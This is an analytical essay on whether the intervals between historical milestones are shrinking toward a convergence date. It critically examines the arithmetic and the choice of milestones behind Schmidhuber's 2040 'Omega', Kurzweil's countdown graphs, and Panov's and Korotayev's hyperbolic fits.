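# Whether the intervals between major events in history are shrinking, or memory makes it look so

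## What the claim says and the arithmetic behind it

Accelerating history is the idea that the intervals between major turning points have been getting shorter. A bolder version adds that the intervals are on course to reach zero on a date in the near future. Defenders of the idea usually start from an event list, which dates the events an author counts as major turning points. Each event on the list is a milestone, and the time from one milestone to the next is an interval.

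One version of the argument, in the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), covers only computing. It starts with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623. About two centuries later, between 1834 and 1840, Charles Babbage conceived the program-controlled computer. A century after that, between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing worked out the theory and Konrad Zuse built the first working computer of this type. Half a century later, in 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web. Each interval is about half the one before. Schmidhuber therefore expected the next radical change by 2015, a quarter of a century after the Web, and expected the series of ever-faster revolutions to end around 2040.

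People who argue about this tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether the milestones that authors list crowd together toward the present, which can be checked by subtracting dates. The second is whether technology and society really changed faster in recent centuries than in earlier ones. A list alone can't answer this, because its author chose the entries, and Schmidhuber himself suggests that the crowding may come from memory, which could give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. The third is whether a trend that has held until now will continue. Someone can accept that change has accelerated and still reject the forecast that it will keep accelerating. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, finds an extremely regular acceleration up to about 2029, and interprets that date as the point after which the pace of change will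 start to fall.

### Fitting infinitely many events into a finite time

The interval ratio, q, is the length of an interval divided by the length of the one before it. In the computing series q is about one half. Suppose that q stays constant and below one, and that the next interval after some milestone will last d years. The interval after that lasts qd years, the following one q²d, and so on, so the total time left is

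S = d + qd + q²d + q³d + …

Everything after the first term is the same sum again, multiplied by q. So S = d + qS, which gives

S = d / (1 − q).

The series has infinitely many intervals, but their total length, S, is finite. Adding S to the date of the milestone gives the convergence date, when the intervals would reach zero. Schmidhuber calls this date Omega, after Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's "Omega point". For computing, the milestone is 1990, d is 25 and q is ½, so S is 50 years and the convergence date is 2040. When the ratio is one half, the convergence date is as far after the latest milestone as the previous milestone is before it (1940, 1990, 2040).

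The convergence date depends heavily on q. With the 25 years unchanged, raising q to ⅔ moves the date from 2040 to 2065, and raising it to 0.9 moves it to 2240. At q = 1 the milestones stay evenly spaced forever, so there is no convergence date.

Such a series can't literally continue to its end. On the schedule that starts from 1990, the time left halves with every milestone. About 18 days would remain after the tenth and about 25 minutes after the twentieth, with infinitely many world-changing breakthroughs still to come. The convergence date is best understood as the date by which the pattern must have broken, though the arithmetic doesn't determine how. Progress might run far beyond human comprehension, or the intervals might just stop shrinking.

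### Exponential along the list, hyperbolic on the calendar

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "exponential". Schmidhuber writes that the intervals decline exponentially, and he is right if they are numbered by their place in the list, since the nth interval is the first one multiplied by q to the power n − 1. The same events follow a different curve when plotted against calendar time instead of n.

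To see this, turn the sum around. If T is the convergence date and t is the date of a milestone, then the time left, T − t, equals d / (1 − q), and the next interval is (1 − q)(T − t). An interval of d years amounts to a rate of 1/d events per year. The event rate is therefore

1 / [(1 − q)(T − t)],

a constant divided by the time remaining. This is hyperbolic growth: growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so that the formula becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate throughout, and however large the quantity gets, it is finite on every date one cares to name.

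The table below compares exponential and hyperbolic growth. Both rates start at one event per century in 1840 and double by 1940. The exponential rate then keeps doubling every hundred years, while the hyperbolic rate doubles in 50 years, then 25, then 12.5.

| Year | Years per event, hyperbolic rate (T = 2040, q = ½) | Years per event, exponential rate (doubling every 100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 100 | 100 |
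| 1940 | 50 | 50 |
| 1990 | 25 | 35 |
| 2015 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 2039 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 2140 | no value | 12.5 |

In Korotayev's growth law for the hyperbolic case, the event rate y increases at a speed of y²/C, where C is a constant. When y doubles, it therefore rises four times as fast, compared with twice as fast under exponential growth.

Events that arrive at an exponentially growing rate also get closer together, but they don't converge on a date. Their intervals shrink roughly like 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, or 100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ratio of the second interval to the first is one half, as in the computing series, but the later ratios are two thirds, three quarters and four fifths. They rise toward one, and the sum of the intervals grows without limit. Shrinking intervals therefore imply a convergence date only if the ratio stays constant, and a list of four or five milestones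 with uncertain dates may be too short to show whether it does.

Korotayev faults Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), on this point. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but an exponential function has no singularity, a point at which it becomes infinite. Korotayev refitted a list that Kurzweil had taken from Theodore Modis, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. The hyperbola y = 2.054 / (2029 − t) fitted the list with an R² of 0.999 (a perfect fit would score 1), compared with 0.28 for the best exponential curve. In the rate formula above, the constant 2.054 corresponds to a q of about 0.51, so the intervals in this list also roughly halve.

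Akop Nazaretyan uses a third label, "logarithmic law", for intervals that shrink in geometric progression, in a passage that the P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time* reproduces. This label also fits in a sense, because the count of milestones goes up by one each time the remaining time falls by the factor q. All three labels can describe the same series, depending on which quantities an author plots against each other.

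### A convergence date from three events

If q is constant, three dates are enough to calculate where the series ends. Call them t₁, t₂ and t₃. The ratio q is (t₃ − t₂) / (t₂ − t₁), and the next interval is q(t₃ − t₂). Dividing that by 1 − q and simplifying gives

T = t₃ + (t₃ − t₂)² / [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)].

An invented list has milestones in 1200, 1700 and 1900. The intervals are 500 and 200 years, so q is 0.4, and T = 1900 + 200² / (500 − 200), or about 2033. From the same three dates, the next milestone should come 80 years after the last, in 1980. This forecast is useful because it can be checked long before the convergence date.

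Numerical analysts call the formula Aitken's delta-squared process. It is the simplest case of the Shanks transformation, which *Hadronic tau decays at higher orders in QCD* (2026), a particle-physics paper, describes as a classical technique for speeding up slowly converging sequences. Didier Sornette's *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* (1997) applies an algebraically identical formula to dates to estimate when a system will fail, and notes that three terms give the exact limit if the series is geometric.

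In real series, the ratio between neighbouring gaps is only roughly constant. Sornette and Zhou, in *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent* (2002), tried the method on a falling stock market, where the gaps between successive low points of the S&P 500 index grew from 69 days to 105, 170 and then 305. Because the gaps were growing instead of shrinking, the formula gave a date for the start of the decline. Three overlapping sets of three dates gave 1 June, 3 July and 2 September 2000. Sornette and Zhou considered these compatible with the 9 August they got from fitting the whole price curve. Still, the ratio between neighbouring gaps had risen from 1.52 to 1.79, which was enough to spread the estimates over three months in a series less than two years long.

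The formula is this sensitive because it divides by the difference between two intervals, and a modest error in one date can change that difference a lot. For example, two of the milestones in Schmidhuber's computing series are ranges of years. With the end of each range, the dates are 1840, 1941 and 1990, and the formula gives 2036. With the beginning of each range, they are 1834, 1931 and 1990, and it gives 2082. Testing the assumption behind the calculation takes at least four dates, because some ratio fits any three exactly.

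### Reading a log-log plot

Longer lists usually appear as a log-log plot, a graph with both axes marked in powers of ten. The step from 10 to 100 years takes up as much room as the step from one million to ten million, so the Stone Age and the Internet fit on one page. The horizontal axis shows the age of each event, counted back from when the list was made. The vertical axis shows the interval from that event to the next. Any power law, y = kxˢ, is a straight line of slope s on such a graph, because log y = log k + s log x.

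If each interval is a constant fraction q of the one before, and the convergence date is near the present, a log-log plot of interval against age gives a line of slope one. The interval after an event is (1 − q) times the time from that event to the convergence date, which nearly equals the event's age for anything more than a few centuries old. With q at one half, an event 10,000 years old should have a successor 5,000 years later, and an event 1,000 years old should have one 500 years later, so a tenfold drop in age goes with a tenfold drop in the interval. The height of the line gives q, and a smaller q puts the line higher. Evenly spaced events would lie on a level line.

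Korotayev plots the event rate against the time remaining, so the line slopes down instead of up, and his fitted slope is −1.003. The choice of axes also lets a reader tell exponential from hyperbolic growth by eye. When only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth is a curve. On a log-log plot, the reverse is true.

A straight line is weaker evidence here than it looks, because no interval on the list can be longer than the age of the event that opens it. The old events, which make up most of the line, also provide almost no information about the convergence date. For a milestone 10,000 years old, moving that date from 2030 to 2100 changes the time from the milestone to convergence by less than one per cent. The estimated date therefore depends on the last few points, which represent recent events whose importance is the hardest to judge.

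### From von Neumann to Vinge

The popular name for the endpoint, "singularity", goes back to a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Ulam recalled discussing how accelerating technological progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no date for the singularity and no list of events. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first wrote about the Singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Ulam's sentence and gave the word a narrower meaning, the creation of intelligence greater than human. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.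 He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, basing those years largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Schmidhuber cites both men as forerunners, but derives his own date from the spacing of past events.

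## Schmidhuber's case that each interval is half the last

The 2040 date first appeared at the end of *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), a technical report about learning machines, where Schmidhuber wondered how long the theories he had described would take to have their full impact. He picked out the greatest moments in computing, from Schickard's calculator to the Web, and extrapolated from their spacing. He called the result "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

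Between 1941 and 1990, relays gave way to tubes, tubes to transistors, and single transistors to chips. Schmidhuber counts none of these changes as a milestone in this series, because he considers faster switches predictable, incremental progress. But three years later, in a longer history, he listed the first commercial computers among the milestones of about 1960. Adding 1960 to the computing series would break the pattern of halving, because the intervals would fall from 101 years to 19 and then rise to 30.

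### Forty thousand years in lifetimes

In 2006 Schmidhuber extended the idea from computing to the whole history of modern humans. He took a lifetime of 80 years as his unit and counted back from 2040 in powers of two (512 lifetimes, 256, 128 and so on). Near each mark he found developments that fill the major chapters of history books. He allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", which most likely means 10 per cent of the time between the event and 2040. His second paper from that year (Schmidhuber 2006, in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*) has nearly the same list and continues it to 2030. The table below converts the lifetimes into calendar dates.

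| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | 10 per cent margin | What Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | ±4,100 years | Modern humans start colonising the world from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | ±2,000 | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | ±1,000 | Agriculture, first permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | ±510 | Sumer and Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | ±260 | Greek democracy, science and philosophy; major Asian religions |
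| 16 | 760 | ±130 | Book printing in China, spread of Islamic science and culture |
| 8 | 1400 | ±64 | Mongol Empire, guns in China, ocean voyages, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | ±32 | Enlightenment, first steam engines and flying machines |
| 2 | 1880 | ±16 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory of disease |
| 1 | 1960 | ±8 | Post-war society, commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
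| ½ | 2000 | ±4 | Personal computers, the Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |
| ¼ | 2020 | ±2 | Many computers with more raw computing power than a brain |
| ⅛ | 2030 | ±1 | Possibly, machines that keep improving themselves |

The list is appealing because a single rule covers 40,000 years and some of the entries fit it well. Writing, for example, belongs near 3100 BCE, and the early spread of Islam belongs near 760 CE.

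The list isn't independent evidence for 2040, though, because Schmidhuber took that date from the computing series and measured back from it. The two series also don't quite agree. The computing milestones fall roughly 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before 2040, while the marks in lifetimes fall 320, 160, 80 and 40 years before it. The computing series therefore puts the Web in 1990 and the next breakthrough in 2015, while the lifetimes series puts them in 2000 and 2020. The paper's entry for 2020 just refers the reader back to its introduction, where the date is 2015.

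Some entries also list so many events that a few are bound to fall near the target date. The entry for 1400 has a margin from 1336 to 1464. Schmidhuber himself dates Western printing to about 1444, inside the margin, and the Reformation to 72 years later, half a century outside it.

The most recent entries affect the convergence date most, and their dates depend on which event is chosen to represent each entry. If 1880 and 1960 are kept but the Web is given its actual date of 1990, the formula for three dates gives a convergence date of 2008.

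### The bow and arrow

The bow and arrow is the only item in its entry, so it is easier to check. Schmidhuber dates it to about 18,400 BCE. Since he wrote, archaeologists have reported probable arrowheads more than 50,000 years old from Sibudu Cave in South Africa and Grotte Mandrin in France. If they are right, the bow is older than the first milestone on the list.

Without the bow, the first interval on the list is about 30,700 years and the next is 5,100, a ratio of one sixth instead of one half. A defender could easily restore the pattern by replacing the bow with the oldest known pottery, which comes from southern China and is about 20,000 years old. But if a milestone can turn out to be off by more than 30,000 years without harming the pattern, the pattern may come more from having many candidate events to choose from than from the timing of history.

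### Moving the dates in the computing series

The computing series has fewer events and better dates, but it isn't much more stable. Using the ends of the date ranges for Babbage and for Gödel to Zuse gives a convergence date of 2036, while using the beginnings gives 2082. Pairing the end of one range with the beginning of the other gives the extremes, 2031 and 2099.

If the series starts with Schickard and leaves out the Web, the dates 1623, 1840 and 1941 converge in 2029, and 1623, 1834 and 1931 converge in 2014. Schmidhuber also mentions that Leibniz built a calculating machine in 1670. If the series starts there instead, the dates 1670, 1840 and 1941 converge in 2089.

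The predicted date of the next milestone also depends on which end of the ranges is used. The ends give an interval of 24 years after the Web, and so a milestone in about 2014, while the beginnings give 36 years and a milestone in 2026. Schmidhuber's own date of 2015 comes from rounding the intervals to two centuries, one century and half a century. The rounding is reasonable for a rough sketch, but it hides the twelve-year difference between the two predicted dates.

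### From the Big Bang in quarters

Schmidhuber (2022) gives the later version in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*. He says he found the pattern in 2014, and he kept it in his latest revision, from December 2025. He starts with the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang and repeatedly divides by four, counting each result back from "2040 or so". The first division gives 3.5 billion years, when life emerged. Next come mobile, animal-like life (900 million years), mammals (220 million), primates (55 million), hominids (13 million), stone tools (3.5 million), controlled fire (800,000) and anatomically modern humans (200,000). The remaining marks are at 50,000, 13,000, 3,300, 800, 200, 50 and 13 years.

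Dividing by four five times is the same as dividing by 1,024, so the series can also be written in steps of about a thousand. The Big Bang was 13 billion years ago, the first hominids appeared 13 million years ago, and civilisation began 13 thousand years ago. Schmidhuber writes that a final period of 13 years may start soon and perhaps bring more subjective change than the 13 thousand years before it. He tells readers to treat all this with some skepticism.

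A series in which each interval is a quarter of the last is a halving series with every other mark left out, so the change from halves to quarters isn't a contradiction in itself. But each new mark is about 28 per cent further from 2040 than the corresponding mark in the list of lifetimes, and several milestones appear in both versions.

| Milestone | 2006 list | Big Bang series |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans spread across the world | 38,900 BCE | 48,000 BCE |
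| Agriculture and first settlements | 8200 BCE | 11,000 BCE |
| Guns in China | 1400 | 1240 |
| Steam engines and the industrial revolution | 1720 | 1840 |
| Germ theory of disease | 1880 | 1840 |
| World Wide Web | 2000 | 1990 |

Schmidhuber claims that both versions are accurate to within about 10 per cent. For agriculture, a 10 per cent margin around the old date reaches back to about 11,300 years before 2040, and a margin around the new date reaches forward only to 11,700, so the two ranges don't overlap. Some of these developments took centuries, so one can defend either date, but then a claim of 10 per cent accuracy doesn't mean much.

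Schmidhuber divides first and then looks for an important event near the resulting date. He reports that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, and that only quarters seemed to work. The pattern would be more surprising if he had listed the milestones before calculating anything. Trying several ratios, with the freedom to choose events for each, makes a good match easier to find, though it takes statistics to work out how much easier.

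### What was due in 2015 and 2020

The 2003 forecast is the most useful one to score, because in it Schmidhuber named the kind of breakthrough he expected. He was confident that the 2015 upheaval "(if any)" would involve universal learning algorithms and a search like that of a Gödel machine. Universal learning algorithms build on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which an ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. A Gödel machine is a program that searches for proofs that rewriting part of its own code would increase its expected reward, and makes the change when it finds one. Schmidhuber thought the time had come to search the space of all algorithms instead of the limited space offered by feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops.

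The 2003 forecast was wrong about the kind of breakthrough that would come. The advance of the 2010s came from deep neural networks, which have many layers and learn by slightly adjusting the strengths of their connections. Schmidhuber now writes that the mathematically optimal methods are "not yet practically feasible" and that modern AI relies on neural networks, which he calls suboptimal and limited.

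He does deserve some credit for what he wrote between the forecast and its due date. In 2006 he also praised recurrent neural networks, whose feedback loops let them store information over time, as a practical way to learn programs. Schmidhuber (2012), an update of the convergence paper, reports that neural networks had begun to compete with humans in pattern-recognition contests. By then he had good reason to expect a lot from them, but that expectation came from results in his field, not from the interval between Babbage and Zuse.

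The hardware part of the forecast probably came true, at least by Schmidhuber's own measure. He expected the fastest computers to match a brain in raw computing power by 2015, assuming that computers become about 1,000 times faster every decade. In the 2012 update he gave the growth in computing power per euro as 100 to 1,000 times per decade, and in the latest revision of his history he says that computing cost 100 times as much in 2014 as it does now. He put the supercomputers of 2006 at roughly 1 per cent of a brain, so even the slower rate would have brought them to a whole brain in 2016. This may not count as a milestone, however. In a reply printed with the 2012 update, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that the main difficulty in AI is finding the right programs, which faster machines don't supply.

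There is even less to score for 2020. Schmidhuber's first 2006 paper lists no event for that year, and in the second he predicts only that many computers will by then have substantially more raw computing power than a brain. For 2030, which is still ahead, he only asks whether practical Gödel machines will set off runaway self-improvement.

It is hard to think of an outcome that would have counted as a miss. In the second 2006 paper, Schmidhuber says the pattern may give the timing of the next revolution but not its details, so a big event near the right date would be enough. A 10 per cent margin around 2015 runs from mid-2012 to mid-2017, and one around 2020 runs from 2018 to 2022. Together they cover about nine years, in a decade full of AI news. The other reading of the computing series allows 2026 as well. If nothing suitable happened, he could still say it was too early to tell, since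 he warns that the significance of recent events is the hardest to judge. A real test would have required choosing the kind of event, the time window and the judge in advance. Only the 2003 forecast came close to that, and it was wrong about the kind of event.

The later series omits the 2015 and 2020 entries and goes straight from 1990 to the late 2020s. Thirteen years before 2040 is 2027, but Schmidhuber writes "more or less the year 2029", when many people expect cheap AIs to have the power of a human brain. He dates the ideas behind the deep-learning boom to 1990 and 1991, and credits his own team in Munich in particular. He makes a serious argument for this and acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest. But it means he uses an upheaval that most people noticed in the 2010s and 2020s to support a milestone in 1990.

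Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello complained in 2012 that the breakthroughs Schmidhuber listed were "tendentiously picked" to suit the kind of AI he worked on. Their own view of the field now looks mistaken. They wrote that toddlers were far more eloquent than any machine, chose IBM's question-answering system Watson as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium, and thought the neural networks Schmidhuber admired had nothing to do with language, though ChatGPT is a neural network. Their complaint about selection still stands, because it concerns how he built the series and would hold even if AI changed the world in 2040.

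### Born in 1963

Schmidhuber raised a more personal version of this objection before his critics did. In both 2006 papers he says that he was born in 1963, would very much like to witness the convergence date, and probably shouldn't expect to live long past 2040 (the 80 years he uses as a lifetime would end in 2043). He says he might therefore find patterns that fit his wishes and ignore others. He then asks whether memory alone could make the intervals seem to shrink.

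Other people have suspected the same of futurists in general. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that their dates matched the years in which they would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date still within the forecaster's lifetime.

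The law did poorly on a larger sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. A blog post about the data, *AI timeline predictions*, found that over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. For 65 of the predictions, the date could be compared with the forecaster's expected death, assuming a life expectancy of 80. AI would arrive before the expected death in 31 cases and after it in 34. The dates also didn't cluster around the end of the forecaster's life, as they would if the law held.

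Another check is whether older people give shorter forecasts. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would place it 50 years ahead and a 60-year-old would place it 20 years ahead. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, which is practically zero, and concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for predictions of human-level AI.

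So forecasters have no general habit that would justify dismissing a date like 2040 because of the forecaster's age. Schmidhuber himself may still have such a habit, though a motive wouldn't make his pattern false. It does matter that his method gave him so much freedom to choose the events, the ratio and the dates within each range, because a motive could have influenced those choices. If he had used the start of each of his two ranges in the computing series instead of rounding, he would have been 119 at the convergence date.

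## The case from milestone lists pooled from many authors

Schmidhuber chose his own milestones, so a sceptic can blame the pattern on his taste. Pooled lists are meant to answer this objection. If many people's lists of past turning points all fall on one line, no single author's taste explains it.

### Kurzweil's countdown

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil printed several versions of a graph, "Countdown to Singularity", that plots the interval after each event against the event's age. On the log-log version, the points run down a nearly straight line from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the Web. With a linear horizontal axis, the same points form a curve that stays high for billions of years and then drops almost vertically at the present.

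Kurzweil also plotted 15 lists on the same axes to show that he hadn't just picked convenient events, including ones from Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the biochemist Paul Boyer, and Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster. The lists differ in their dates and in which events they include, so the points form a broad band, but the band slopes the same way throughout.

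Another graph shows only Modis's "canonical milestones", of which Kurzweil used 27. Modis had compiled them from many of the same sources, so this graph doesn't independently confirm the pooled one. It is easier to check, though, because Modis published his dates. Korotayev finds the main countdown graph a bit more convincing, but he couldn't reconstruct its data, so he analysed Modis's list instead.

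Kurzweil infers that biological evolution and technology are one continuous process, in which each stage supplies the tools for the next, which therefore arrives sooner. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. His date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from projections of computing power rather than from the graph. He expects machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both 2045 and his date for human-level AI, 2029. It again divides history into six epochs, each building on the last, but its forecasts depend mainly on the falling price of computation.

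### Panov's twenty revolutions

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented a similar series at an astronomy seminar in November 2003. He calls his milestones "biospheric revolutions" or phase transitions, and starts with the origin of life. The table below uses his 2005 Russian list, as Korotayev reproduces it. Where Panov gives a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint.

| Panov's milestone | Date | Interval to the next (years) | Interval ratio |
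|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion | |
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 950 million | 0.38 |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million years ago | 315 million | 0.33 |
| Reptiles dominate the land | 235 million years ago | 169 million | 0.54 |
| Dinosaurs die out, mammals take over | 66 million years ago | 43.5 million | 0.26 |
| Many new genera of apes | 22.5 million years ago | 18.1 million | 0.42 |
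| First hominids | 4.4 million years ago | 2.6 million | 0.14 |
| First stone tools | 1.8 million years ago | 1.15 million | 0.44 |
| Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 years ago | 250,000 | 0.22 |
| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 | 1.10 |
| Neanderthal culture, burials | 125,000 years ago | 85,000 | 0.31 |
| Advanced hunting tools, widespread art | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 | 0.35 |
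| Agriculture | 10,500 years ago | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| States and writing | 3500 BCE | 2,850 | 0.57 |
| Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 650 BCE | 1,160 | 0.41 |
| Start of the Middle Ages | 515 | 985 | 0.85 |
| Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 335 | 0.34 |
| Steam, electricity, telegraph | 1835 | 115 | 0.34 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | 0.36 |
| Fall of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | | |

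The ratios range from 0.14 to 1.10, and one interval is longer than the one before it. But the variation doesn't build up in either direction, and on average each interval is about 37 per cent as long as the previous one.

Panov estimated the ratio and the convergence date together. He assumed that the dates follow a geometric progression, in which the nth milestone falls at

tₙ = T − L / αⁿ,

where T is the convergence date, L is the whole span since the origin of life (about four billion years) and α is the factor by which each interval is shorter than the last. In the terms used for Schmidhuber's series, α is 1/q. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports Panov's results as α = 2.67, which makes q about 0.375, and T = 2004.

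When Panov gave his talk, 2004 was still in the near future, but it had passed by the time his list appeared in print in 2005. He took the date to mark the end of a regime, so he didn't need to postpone it when nothing infinite happened. He went on to study the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

### From intervals to a rate

Korotayev had serious doubts when he first came across Panov's and Modis's calculations, and he still objects to many of their milestones and dates. But he changed his mind about the overall pattern after fitting the same equation to both lists.

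He starts by turning each interval into an event rate. Panov's 115 years between 1835 and 1950, for example, become 0.0087 events per year. He assigns this rate to the event that opens the interval, so the last milestone on a list has no rate of its own and only marks the end of the interval before it. Then he supposes some convergence date T, works out how many years each event lies before T, and fits a power law:

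y = C / (T − t)^β.

Here y is the event rate, t is the date of the event, and C and β are constants. He fits this as a straight line on a log-log plot by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and picks the T that gives the best fit. If β is exactly one, this is the hyperbolic rate that a constant interval ratio implies.

| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
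| Milestones | 27 | 20 |
| First milestone | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life, 4 billion years ago |
| Best-fitting event rate | 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003 | 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev had expected the equations to be fairly similar, but was astonished by how close they were. He was most impressed by the exponents, which both came out almost exactly at one, even more than by the two-year gap between the dates. He rounds the exponents down to one and gets a simple rule that the number of major shifts per year is roughly two divided by the years remaining before the convergence date. Two hundred years before that date, major shifts come about once a century. Two thousand years before it, they come once a millennium, and two billion years before it, once every billion years.

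Korotayev compared the bibliographies for Modis's and Panov's lists and found no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another nine were translations into Russian. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Both include the Cambrian explosion, but Modis dates it to 430 million years ago and Panov to about 550 million. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov has seven, and few of them match well.

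### How much the fit establishes

The equation describes Modis's dates well, with an R² of 0.999, but its ordinary errors are around 20 per cent, not the tenth of a per cent that the R² might suggest. The R² is so high because it measures misses on a logarithmic scale, relative to a very wide spread. The intervals in Modis's list run from six billion years down to 45 years, so a miss of 50 per cent barely affects it. One of the two worst misses is the interval after the first mammals, which is about 108 million years according to the equation and 71 million according to Modis's dates. Most of the other misses are much smaller.

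The convergence date is much less certain than the slope. Fixing it at 2010 or 2050 and refitting the line to Modis's dates lowers R² only from 0.9989 to 0.9988, and even 2100 gives 0.998. The date depends on the last few milestones, which are irregularly spaced. Modis's last four are 1775, 1900, 1950 and 1995. The formula for three dates gives a convergence date of 1983 from the first three of these and 2400 from the last three, because the interval after 1950 was nearly as long as the one before it.

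Panov's list has the same problem. Panov got 2004 from it and Korotayev got 2027, because Panov fitted the dates themselves and Korotayev fitted the intervals. The last three dates on the list give 2014. Korotayev warns against taking the close match between convergence dates too seriously, saying it involves a high degree of coincidence. Other authors, using their own lists and methods, have got quite different dates. He cites Sergey Grinchenko, who put the turning point at 1981, and Henry Adams, who in 1909 got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another.

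The agreement between the constants, 2.1 and 1.9, isn't very informative either. If each interval is a constant fraction q of the one before, C equals 1 / (1 − q), so C mostly reflects how finely an author divides the past. If Modis had left out every other milestone, each interval would be about a quarter of the one before instead of half, and C would fall from 2 to about 1.3. The convergence date and the exponent would stay roughly the same. C also depends on where in the interval the rate is placed. Korotayev places it at the start, and he notes that a calculation by Alexey Fomin places it in the middle, which brings the constant closer to one.

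Authors in this field divide the past very differently. The editors' introduction to a special issue of the Journal of Big History (2024) describes one sequence, by Nick Hoggard, with a scaling factor of about 4.67, and another, by Grinchenko, with a factor of about 15. The editors conclude that the field needs more precisely defined criteria for choosing a sequence. Sequences with different factors could still converge on the same date, just as skipping milestones changes the factor but not the date. But anyone who believes one particular factor is a law of nature has to explain why the others fit too.

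The exponent is the strongest part of the result, because neither evenly spaced events nor an exponentially rising rate would produce a straight line with an exponent of one. Korotayev correctly points out that neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit his equation, but the result is less surprising for Panov's list than this suggests, because Panov had already fitted a geometric progression. Korotayev showed in a 2018 appendix that the hyperbolic rate follows from that progression. Modis's work has no such overlap with Korotayev's equation.

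The article *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* provides a third list, of technological transitions over the past 40,000 years. It finds that the same kind of hyperbola describes their rate with an R² of 0.99. Because the list is limited to technology, it avoids mixing events as different as the extinction of the dinosaurs and the invention of printing.

### A peak or a take-off

Korotayev reads the convergence date as a sign that the old law will soon stop holding. He argues mainly by analogy with world population, which followed a hyperbola of the same form, with a convergence date also close to 2027, until growth fell below the curve in the early 1970s, decades before the formula would have become infinite. He thinks the pace of change in general has also begun to slow, and that 2027 or 2029 roughly marks an inflection point, after which the pace will keep falling in the long run.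 He notes that Modis also expects deceleration, from a peak around 2000.

Kurzweil expects the pace to keep rising through 2029 and 2045, but he writes that growth rates will stay finite, though extraordinarily large. He and Korotayev therefore agree that the mathematical singularity won't happen, but disagree about whether change will speed up or slow down as the date approaches. Korotayev points out that his date of 2029 matches one Kurzweil has named. But in the 2016 forecast Korotayev cites, 2029 was when Kurzweil expected people to achieve immortality. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was still 2045.

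Neither list can settle this, because both end in the 1990s. Taken literally, Korotayev's equation for the Modis–Kurzweil list puts the milestones after 1995 in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. If acceleration had continued, the past fifteen years should contain four shifts as important as the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev would expect fewer. People could count them, but they would first have to agree on what makes an event that important. Recent AI systems make this harder because their eventual effects are still unknown.

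The last intervals don't show a clear slowdown either, since one is slightly longer than predicted and the other slightly shorter. For the milestone in 1950, the simple equation predicts an interval of about 38 years, while Modis's list has 45. Panov's equation predicts about 43 years, and his list has 41. Korotayev's claim that deceleration has begun must therefore depend on population, economic growth and technology data from outside the lists.

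Korotayev put the slowdown more strongly in an interview with IQ.HSE, a site of his university, where he describes global acceleration as over. The same page says that he and his colleagues predict a "technological singularity" in 2106, which they don't expect to be the high point of progress. "Singularity" here doesn't refer to the date from the lists, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

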